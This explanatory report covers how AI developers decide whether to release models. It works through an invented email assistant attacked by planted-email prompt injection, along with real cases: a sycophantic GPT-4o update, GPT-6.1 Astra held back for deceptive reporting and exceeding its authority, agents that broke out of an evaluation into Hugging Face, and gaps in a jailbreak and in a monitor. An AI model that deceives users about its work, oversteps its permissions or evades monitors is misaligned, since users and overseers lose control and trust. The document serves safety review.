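Outsiders can check a result only if they know how testers got it. McCaslin's group points to industries where companies controlled the evidence about their own products. The drug company Merck, for example, obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. Publishing also helps when a company has nothing to hide, because AI testing is new and often rushed, and outside experts may notice mistakes that a tired team missed.

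But some details would help attackers. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the model. It also advises evaluators to hold back dangerous test material, and a large part of other test sets, because developers may end up training later models on the questions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds commercially sensitive information, such as details of computing power and training, to the list of what may be withheld. Commercial sensitivity is a legitimate reason, but it protects the company more than the public, so readers should be able to tell why a detail was withheld.

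Security doesn't explain all the gaps in the three system cards. An account of elicitation or an example question might help an attacker, although a developer can black out the sensitive words in the question. But it is hard to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which test results would have changed the developer's mind. Reed and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies weigh their evidence as a whole and find it hard to commit to a rule in advance. They still want developers to publish a provisional list of results that would signal higher risk.

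The usual compromise is to write a full version for a few trusted readers and a reduced one for everyone else. ISED describes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive material, and the developer may get full details of the weaknesses so that it can fix them. STREAM lets a developer withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if an independent party has seen it and vouches for that part in the published report. Anthropic has given a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

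This arrangement is sensible, but it has drawbacks. The public has to trust an outsider whom the company usually chose, and far fewer people can look for mistakes. The company also has a strong say in what counts as sensitive, and an embarrassing finding can look like a dangerous one. Outsiders can limit this influence by listing the kinds of information the company removed, as Transluce may report what OpenAI refused to show it. Reviewers could also miss important details if a company in a hurry writes only the public version and gives them that.

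In the invented launch, the company would withhold the wording of the planted email but could safely publish the number of testers, their hours and the excluded threats. The 31-hour result is harder to decide on because, while the attack still works, publishing it would show criminals that a week's effort might succeed. Once the company has repaired the weakness and testers have failed to break the repair, that risk mostly disappears, and the company should publish the result and how many attempts the repair took.

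## Making the launch decision

The invented company's reviewers know that one tester found a repeatable way to take money through a planted email (T1), that nobody has fixed the weakness, and that it meets the blocking criterion. They could still disagree about whether to launch. One might apply the criterion and block the launch, another might ask how much the weakness is likely to cost, and a third might ask whether anyone can argue convincingly that the assistant is safe enough. Reviewers of real systems choose among the same methods, and their choice can affect the decision as much as the test results do.

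### Blocking criteria

With a blocking criterion, reviewers need to know only whether any skilled outsider in the test got a repeatable payment within 40 hours. They don't have to estimate how many such outsiders exist, and good results on other threats can't make up for a bad result on T1.

Strong results can easily hide a weak one when a company combines them into one score. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes rating an AI agent out of 100 on its behaviour in tests, the quality of the instructions and information it works with, its compliance with the rules that apply to it, and the organisation's ability to control it in operation. The overall score is a geometric mean, so one low rating reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. Even so, an agent with three ratings of 95 and one of 40 would get a respectable-looking 77, compared with 81 for the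 ordinary average.

Bousetouane therefore adds "hard blocks", such as a critical safety failure or a breach of the limits on tool use. Any one of these caps the score below the level needed for release, however good the other ratings are. Missing evidence also blocks a release. Bousetouane works for the company that makes the software that calculates the score, and so has an interest in its adoption, but the arithmetic applies to any combined score.

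Governments and developers have favoured fixed limits for the most severe risks. In 2023 the UK government suggested that developers set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if those safeguards weren't in place. Anthropic had just published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took this approach and included a promise to pause. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of such policies. OpenAI's rule from December 2023 was unusually clear. The company could deploy a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was rated "medium" or below on a four-level scale, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for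 reviewing frontier AI models* (2023).

A blocking criterion covers only failures that somebody thought to write down, and even when its limit is clear, the evidence about whether a model has crossed it may not be. When Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below its threshold for automating AI research, it admitted that such judgements were becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. This is a good default, since a weak test then leads to more safeguards instead of fewer, though some models will get expensive safeguards they don't need.

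A company can also rewrite its own rule. By April 2025, OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before a model with "High" capability could be deployed. That standard leaves more to judgement than a maximum rating does. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Such changes may be justified, because the early thresholds were partly guesses. But a fixed rule is most useful when it is hard to obey, which is also when a company will be most tempted to find fault with the wording.

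### Weighing expected costs

Reviewers who weigh costs want a number from the test, namely how likely an attack is to succeed. They combine it with other numbers to compare the options:

net value = value of the feature − cost of safeguards − (attackers × chance of success × loss per success)

The invented company believes letting the assistant pay invoices is worth $1.2 million a year. Suppose 100 capable attackers a year try to exploit the assistant, each has a 50% chance of success, and each success costs the company $40,000. The expected loss from attacks is 100 × 0.5 × $40,000, or $2 million a year, so a full launch would lose the company a net $0.8 million a year on average.

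The company could instead make users confirm each payment. Suppose this costs $0.3 million a year, including lost business from annoyed users, and cuts the attackers' chance of success to 5%. The expected loss from attacks then falls to $0.2 million, and payments become worth launching.

| Invented launch, net value per year | 100 attackers | 10 attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Payments as tested | −$0.8 million | +$1.0 million |
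| Payments with a confirmation step | +$0.7 million | +$0.88 million |
| No payments | $0 | $0 |

If there are only ten attackers, the best option on these figures is to launch with a known vulnerability. The same 400 hours of testing can therefore support opposite decisions, depending on the number of attackers in the threat model.

The confirmation step costs $300,000 and saves $18,000 per attacker, so it pays for itself once there are about 17 attackers. A full launch loses money if there are more than 60. The company therefore needs only a rough forecast of whether there will be closer to ten attackers or a hundred.

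If the company can't tell whether to expect ten attackers or a hundred, it can compare the two possible mistakes. Adding the confirmation step wastes $120,000 if there are only ten, while leaving it out costs $1.5 million if there are a hundred. Adding the step is therefore the better choice on average if the company sees even an 8% chance of a hundred attackers.

The success rates are also uncertain. One in five testers broke the assistant in 40 hours, and the company assumes 50% for real attackers because some will have more time or will copy a working attack. If the true figure were 20%, a full launch against a hundred attackers would net $0.4 million, less than the $0.7 million with a confirmation step. The 5% success rate assumed with the confirmation step is less certain because nobody has tested the step. If it cut success only to 25%, payments would lose $0.1 million.

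A cost comparison can also hide who bears the losses. The company collects most of the $1.2 million, while the stolen money belongs to its users. If the company doesn't refund them and counts only its own income and costs, a full launch looks profitable however many attackers there are, unless customers leave or sue. The total also doesn't show how the losses are spread among users. With ten attackers, the expected loss is five thefts of $40,000 each. The total would be the same if all 200,000 users lost a dollar each, but few people would consider the two outcomes equally bad.

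Calculating expected loss is much less reliable for catastrophic risks, because the loss is enormous and the probability is tiny and mostly guesswork. Changing the estimated probability from one in a million to one in ten thousand raises the expected loss a hundredfold, even if the evidence favors neither figure.

Developers nevertheless use a looser version of it. OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it assesses residual risk, and Anthropic's rewritten policy includes a "risk-benefit determination". thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that every such decision is ultimately a weighing of risks against benefits, but sees the wording as one more step towards never letting a risk stop a release. His worry seems reasonable if nobody writes the quantities down, because reviewers then have only a general feeling that the benefits are larger, and no specific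 estimate, such as "100 attackers", to dispute.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, reviewers use test results as evidence for particular steps in an argument. They ask whether the whole argument holds, including the steps that no test covered.

A safety case for the invented assistant might claim that an outsider cannot make it send a payment, because the mail filter catches planted instructions, the model ignores any that get through, and the user confirms every payment. The T1 attack got past the filter and the model, so the argument now depends entirely on the confirmation step. The safety case would have to show that users read what they are confirming. People who approve thirty invoices a week may stop reading them, and attacking the assistant would not reveal this. An advantage of writing a safety case is that somebody has to notice such a gap.

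Aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but admits that it will be hard to make an AI safety case as rigorous as an aircraft's, because each new level of capability brings behaviour not seen before. These guidelines cover training rather than release. By November, OpenAI required its researchers to link every job that runs AI agents to an approved safety case, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026).

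Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its policy used to tie required safeguards to fixed AI Safety Levels, but version 3.0 calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low. thezvi objects that Anthropic both makes the argument and judges it. A company that badly wants to launch can always find an argument that it thinks is convincing. Under the old levels, Anthropic would at least have had to admit that it was breaking a promise if it launched without the required safeguards. Defenders of the rewrite believe it still pushes the company to improve its safeguards. Fixed levels had also become hard to apply, as Opus 4.6 showed.

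The best protection is probably to assign someone outside the launch team to attack the case, with enough time to do it properly. A blocking criterion can also be part of a safety case, as a step that must hold regardless of the rest of the argument.

### Deciding the invented launch

The T1 criterion is met, so the invented company can't release the assistant with its current payment feature. Read literally, the criterion blocks the whole release, but the company could comply by removing that feature, since the assistant then couldn't make an unauthorised payment. The weakness would remain, so the company would still have to check whether a planted email could make the assistant do something else, such as forward a user's mail.

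A new guess that there will be only ten attackers is a poor reason to abandon the criterion, which the reviewers agreed on before anyone knew the result. With ten attackers, the cost comparison favours a full launch over the confirmation step by $0.12 million, which is tiny compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. A full launch would also expose users to a theft that the company already knows how to commit.

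So the company withholds payments, builds the confirmation step and tests it with the known attack and five new attempts of 40 hours each. If the step works as well as hoped, and each tester has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the five succeeds is still about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If that attack were repeatable, the rule would block payments again, even though the cost comparison puts their value at $0.7 million. The company might then decide that its criterion is too strict, but anyone who remembers the first test is likely to be somewhat sceptical of a change.

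### Who recommends, who decides and who can refuse

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages: research in closed environments, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and each review covers the model and its safeguards together. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it knows least then about how the model will behave. Once people start using the model for real work, its alignment and the controls around it matter more. When reviewers decide on the public release, they can therefore draw on months of internal use as well as tests, provided someone tells them what went wrong.

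The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own safety leaders, can recommend approving a deployment, running more evaluations or adding stronger protections. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. In 2023 the full board had a veto. The committee later became an independent board committee that could delay a release until the model met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. For models in the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish company also have an oversight role.

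OpenAI's November account says that the group "may" review a determination, so it is not entirely clear how often it does. The details could also change, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the framework in August.

Anthropic's policy is harder to apply to a single launch. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May 2026. Version 3.0, the rewrite three months earlier, had given a chance to veto large advances in capability to the chief executive, another senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But thezvi found no step in version 3.0 that a model must pass before release, and considers this its most serious omission. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its deployed models every three to six months, and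 for a new model it explains how the risks differ from those in the last report. It still assesses each model's capabilities at release, so reviewers get test results, but on thezvi's account they have no rule under which bad results would stop the release.

Later versions strengthened outside scrutiny a little. Under version 3.2, the trust approves the choice of external reviewers for the Risk Reports, and Anthropic has to brief the trust regularly. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic can pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not restore the obligation the company gave up.

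Meta names the people who decide, which makes its process the easiest of the three to follow. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a risk level to the model without safeguards, and that level determines the protections it needs before Meta can consider deploying it. After the research or product team reviews the residual risk, one of the two officers approves the model, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. The director works under the Chief AI Officer, who has to approve deployments. Meta's board oversees compliance across the company's products.

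Naming two officers makes it clear whom to blame for a bad decision. But the same two officers, along with the internal governance team, receive staff reports of breaches of Meta's framework, so an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer approved a model too soon might reasonably hesitate to report it. For years, Anthropic has let staff raise concerns anonymously with a designated officer, a role included in the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and it has since added other channels.

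None of the three companies gives an outsider the final decision on a launch. Their boards can intervene, but a board that hears about a launch from the executives who want it depends heavily on how those executives describe the test results.

### GPT-4o: good scores and uneasy experts

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began to roll out an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how the company decided to release it.

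OpenAI's automated evaluations of the model's usefulness and personality generally looked good. OpenAI had also given the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users with the update seemed to like it. Experienced staff had also spot-checked the model by talking to it, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", but they weren't trying to make it fail. Some of them said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

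The experts had misgivings, but the other evidence favored launching, and the reviewers went ahead because users had responded well. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the problem was clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

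The user trial was a poor guide because it measured success partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had also added as a reward in training. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. People often prefer a model that agrees with them, so sycophancy probably improved the trial's results, and a larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

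The safety evaluations that could block an OpenAI launch didn't help either, because they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Staff also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with behaviour, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. The promise is sensible but hard to apply, because experts probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless. If every misgiving stopped a launch, few updates would ship. A more workable rule would require an investigation before launch whenever several experts share a concern they can't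 explain. The public exposed the problem in two days, so a short investigation might well have found it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a bar nobody outside can see

Seventeen months later, OpenAI made the opposite decision. On 28 September 2026, it said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Its reports to users about the work it had done also fell short.

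In some tests, GPT-6.1 Astra didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor. It would carry on with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had also become better at finishing difficult jobs. Jain described the choice as a trade-off, since a model that gives up less easily at obstacles may also be more willing to push past limits. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that, according to OpenAI, a different model caused the network incident of 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training.

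Jain told the Associated Press that OpenAI has an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment, as reported by Beaumont in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, but the bar is not public. The press reports give no score, pass mark or number of tests, and they don't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision. An outsider can't check Jain's claim or tell whether "didn't quite" means a narrow miss.

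It would be especially useful to know whether the bar was a fixed level or the performance of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor that OpenAI had begun releasing to a limited group that month. A bar set by the predecessor would make it easier for risk to rise gradually from one release to the next. A fixed level would avoid this, but OpenAI could lower it without outsiders noticing as long as they don't know what it is.

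It is also unclear whether OpenAI cancelled the release or delayed it. Some reports said OpenAI had scrapped it, but in November the company cited the model as an example of one it holds back when it needs more time to meet its standards. OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep building on the same base model, so it may never release the version that failed, even if it releases a closely related one.

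The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes act on bad alignment results when a launch is only weeks away. It doesn't show whether the company has kept its 2025 promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra's problem showed up in the tests, while GPT-4o's measurements looked good and only the experts had doubts. The promise will be properly tested when the scores are excellent and users are happy, but a few experienced people still think something is wrong.

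### Commercial pressure and self-judgement

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite having commercial reasons to release it. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that having the best model on the market is profitable, that news of the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, and that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic. He gives the company credit for its decision, but thinks it negligent to let any private company decide whether its own potentially dangerous product is safe enough. He wants governments to be able to assess models and make that decision. He also fears that rivals, particularly those trying to catch up, will treat OpenAI's delay as an opportunity.

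California's attorney general made a harsher accusation in November 2026, suing OpenAI over an alleged internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro. The state counts the Hugging Face breach among 80 incidents that it says showed a loss of control. A court has yet to rule on the allegations. They concern internal development more than launch decisions, but they are relevant to launches because the same executives oversee both.

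Jackson doubts that companies announce such delays to make their models sound powerful, as some people suspect, partly because investors seemed to be reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August while it strengthened its safeguards, which is a serious setback to accept just for attention. Its willingness to accept such setbacks is decent evidence that its concern was sincere, but weaker evidence that it would make the same choice if it were short of money or a rival had just overtaken it.

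Anthropic argues that a careful company that stops alone under competitive pressure may make things worse, because developers with weaker safeguards will carry on. As thezvi describes the rewritten policy, Anthropic commits to holding back for safety only when it is in the lead. If its competitors have strong safety measures, it plans at least to match them, unless it has made a considerable effort and failed. The argument has some merit, since a cautious developer that falls far behind loses much of its influence. But any company can use it, and each will tend to think of itself as the careful one. It also gives a reviewer little help with a particular launch, because rivals' behavior doesn't make the model under review any safer.

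OpenAI has invited outside assessors to examine parts of its work. In September 2026 it also said it would work with other developers on common standards and push for an international approach to deciding when development should slow or stop. Shared standards would address much of the competitive problem, because a company that failed a common test would know its rivals had to pass the same one. They would do less to solve the problem of companies judging themselves if each company still ran the test and interpreted its own result.

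A government reviewer would be more independent than the developer, but would also need a pass mark and depend on the developer for much of the evidence. The developer knows its system best and can act within hours, so it will probably keep making at least the first decision. It can make that decision easier to trust by publishing its criteria before testing, letting testers report directly to the board, and keeping anyone whose bonus depends on the launch date out of the final vote.

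## Launching with limits and reopening the decision

Reviewers can still approve a launch despite a serious weakness if they attach a condition that keeps attackers from using it. Each condition has to match a route in the threat model. "Launch with extra monitoring" is too vague because it doesn't specify which harm the monitoring should stop or how quickly.

### Turning a finding into a condition

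The three threats for the invented email assistant are a planted email (T1), a phishing request (T2) and the assistant exceeding its authority (T3). The usual conditions would work like this.

| Condition (invented launch) | Route it closes | How to test it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove payments | Last step of T1, and unwanted payments in T3 | Try to pay by every remaining route | A planted email might still get the assistant to forward mail |
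| Users confirm each payment | The same steps | Put a false payment among real invoices and count approvals | Users who approve without reading |
| Only verified businesses get access | Anonymous users in T2 | Try to register under a false identity | Stolen accounts |
| Daily cap on mail to new recipients | Large-scale phishing in T2 | Try to exceed the cap with several accounts | Phishing on a small scale |
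| Monitoring that can pause a task | Long tasks that go wrong in T3 | Replay known failures and time the pause | Harm done before the pause |

Each condition is a new safeguard that the original test didn't cover, so testers have to try to defeat it before the launch. They also have to check that it applies to the right person. For example, verifying users does little against T1, because that attacker only needs a victim's email address, though it would make it harder for the attacker to practise on their own account.

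A cap makes each loss smaller without making an attack less likely. If the company capped payments to new suppliers at $2,000, the 50 successful attacks a year in its cost comparison would cost $100,000 instead of $2 million. But an attacker whose email works on many users could take $2,000 from each of twenty users and collect $40,000, as much as one attack took without the cap. A cap per user therefore needs a second limit on the total any one recipient can collect.

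Monitoring conditions need the most careful wording. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can pause or end a conversation. The monitor runs alongside the model, so harm can occur before it intervenes. It doesn't cover one of OpenAI's interfaces for developers, on which the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests on another interface, it can send alerts but can't pause the work automatically. If the invented company relied on a monitor like this, it would have to hold each payment until the monitor had finished. It would also have to pay for the monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that monitoring in OpenAI's own research adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

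### GPT-6 Astra: the finding and the pause

In early August 2026, OpenAI's internal evaluations of Astra showed large gains in coding and cyber skills. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability, the top tier for cyber offence in its framework. It cited those evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores, so outsiders could not verify the finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that a White House official confirmed OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release. The official's confirmation does not corroborate OpenAI's reason for the delay.

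OpenAI paused all internal Astra work that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, including requirements for isolated test environments and better protection of the model's weights. On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new environments first. Only part of that summer's delay came from the Astra finding. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that didn't involve Astra. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

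### From the designation to the release

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical tier, and this time OpenAI published evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of the flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then succeeded with a different one it recalled. OpenAI therefore tested Astra on 20 more recently disclosed flaws, where its best success rate was 31.5%.

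OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack real, well-defended software without help. The model broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this build lacked some of the official release's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official release. It also gained full control of an operating system within 12 hours.

Outside evidence for the designation is mixed. Irregular, the evaluation company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI's threshold is about hardened systems. The designation therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's own work. This is less of a concern because a mistaken designation would mostly mean unnecessary safeguards and delay, which is much less dangerous than OpenAI wrongly judging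 its safeguards good enough.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, after its Safety Advisory Group recommended treating the safeguards as sufficient. The group based its recommendation on an internal report, only a summary of which is public. Outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards, but OpenAI alone judged the remaining risk acceptable. It alone also claimed, based on unspecified "retrospective testing", that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model, although Astra compared less favourably with GPT-5.6 Sol in the UK institute's simulations.

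The broad release helps with defensive work such as reviewing code for weaknesses but blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave fuller access to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to other vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for security professionals.

In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a proof of concept (a demonstration that a flaw can be exploited) with ordinary safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Vetted users still don't get an unrestricted model, because Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI designed these tests to see whether its safeguards obstruct defenders. Since they cover only people who ask openly, the jailbreak tests are better evidence about people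 who try to get around the limits.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would stop some legitimate security work. Some researchers complain that even Daybreak Blue leaves them at a disadvantage against attackers who use downloadable models without safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Their complaint is reasonable, but it supports vetting defenders faster rather than releasing an open version, which anyone could use.

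Vetting users creates new weaknesses. OpenAI's threat model includes criminals who take over a trusted account and approved users who go beyond their permitted work. Individuals must therefore turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue. In November, OpenAI offered a more capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a few customers in Daybreak Red, a tier for offensive testing, and added identity checks and monitoring. Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* describes the model as a version of Astra trained to stay within the targets a researcher has authorised.

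### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards. Three days later, Anthropic switched off both for everyone. The immediate reason was a US government export-control order barring foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

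The order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had used prompts to get past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, says the alleged jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos.

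Anthropic disputed this. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass added little to what attackers already had. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and had an obvious interest in the result.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they considered both extraordinarily strong. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. He didn't say why the controls were lifted, so it is unclear how much the decision depended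 on the classifier.

Before the launch, Anthropic, government bodies and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic said at launch that narrower ones probably existed. So the Amazon report didn't contradict the test results. But Anthropic and the government had no agreement on how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Release reviewers could settle this in advance by writing a criterion for withdrawal alongside the one for launch.

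Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points, and is developing the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of harmful task it works for.
- How little effort it takes to turn into an attack.
- How easily other people can find or obtain it.

The last score can rise as soon as someone publishes the technique, so a company would have to rescore old findings. The first score depends on a comparison with existing tools, which allows the gradual "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

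### When an old result goes stale

If the system, its users or the known attacks change after a test, somebody should check which entries in the threat model are now wrong and repeat the tests that relied on them. Five kinds of event should prompt that check:

- **A changed model.** Even close relatives can differ. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in Astra's family, refused 79.8% of OpenAI's cyber jailbreak prompts, nearly 12 points fewer than Astra.
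- **New tools or permissions.** An assistant that could only read email becomes a different risk once it can pay.
- **A new class of users.** A programme that vetted a few security firms by hand may need different checks for thousands of people. OpenAI now gives its cyber models to defenders at NATO, the EU's cyber agency and several national agencies, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.
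- **A new attack.** Someone publishes a technique or reports one privately, as Amazon's researchers did.
- **An incident or near miss.** This includes incidents at other companies whose products work in a similar way.

A fix can also make a result outdated. Anthropic's new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding, so earlier measurements of how often Fable 5 refuses legitimate work no longer apply.

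OpenAI's dots, launched on 29 September, are an example of new tools and permissions. They run on Astra, but each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, works continuously, and contacts its user by email, text message or Slack. OpenAI therefore ran new tests. In one, it sent each of 100 dots 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, the rule of three would give an upper limit of about one success in 5,500 attacks. But emails sent to the same dot aren't independent, and if dots are the right unit to count, the upper limit is 3% of dots.

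Human testers found weaknesses in how dots asked for confirmation and handled sensitive information. OpenAI changed the rules for confirmation and retested selected scenarios. It launched with some known vulnerabilities because attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and were often hard to reproduce. That may be reasonable, but the invented company has a stricter rule. One repeatable payment blocks its release, however much preparation the attack took.

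Another new test gave dots a series of related tasks. When OpenAI doubled the number of tasks between the first and the last from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate breach of scope rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. None of the breaches was severe, but the result is still a warning for T3, because an assistant that stays within its authority on single tasks may exceed it after a week of them.

Companies can't repeat every test after every change. The invented company could run its fixed set of old attacks each time and save new human testing for changes that affect a threat's access or route, or the safeguards against it.

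### Grading the threat model

Incidents after launch let a company check its threat model against what happened. For each incident or near miss, it can ask whether the threat model listed the threat and ranked it correctly, and whether anyone tested it. If the threat wasn't listed, the company should change how it looks for threats, perhaps by involving outsiders. If it was listed but not tested, the test plan was at fault. If testers tried it and missed the problem, the test was probably weak or unrealistic.

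For the 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI had in effect listed sycophancy as a risk but hadn't tested for it. The Hugging Face breach, in which agents broke out of an evaluation, looks partly like a mistake in ranking risks. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and hadn't monitored all of its other work that used tools. But staff had also let the evaluation continue after an alarm, which the ranking doesn't explain.

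Anthropic expected narrow jailbreaks of Fable 5, tested for them and ranked them as minor, but the government treated one as serious enough to restrict the model. A company should therefore record the reasons for its rankings, so that outsiders can disagree with a specific assumption.

A score based on the grades, such as the share of incidents that the threat model had listed, would underestimate coverage if the testing worked. Suppose a product faces ten equally serious threats, its threat model lists seven, and testing and repairs prevent 80% of the incidents from those seven. For every three incidents from the unlisted threats, the company would see about 1.4 from the listed ones, so only 32% of incidents would come from listed threats, although the list covered 70% of the threats. The company should also grade the threats that caused no known incidents, since it may have ranked some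 of them too high or failed to notice the harm.

### How the invented launch ends

The invented company builds its confirmation step and tests it on 300 volunteers. Each volunteer reviews thirty invoices, one of which is false, and six people (2%) approve the false one. The company counts those payments as unauthorised, because otherwise an attack that fooled a user would never count as a failure under its criterion.

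Even at two per cent, about ten people would lose money if an outsider emailed 1,000 users and the assistant fell for the attack half the time. The company therefore also holds the first payment to any new recipient for a day, and blocks recipients that suddenly appear in several users' accounts.

It then retests T1. Two new testers each spend 40 hours attacking the confirmation step and the hold, starting with the known attack. Neither obtains a repeatable payment, so the result no longer meets the blocking criterion.

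The reviewers had wanted five attempts, and two provide only weak evidence. The company estimates that payments would lose money if a quarter of attackers still succeeded. At that rate, two testers would both fail 56% of the time, and five would all fail 24% of the time. The reviewers still approve payments with confirmation, partly because of the volunteer trial and the hold. They schedule the other 120 hours of testing for the first month after launch, although a stricter review would have required them before launch.

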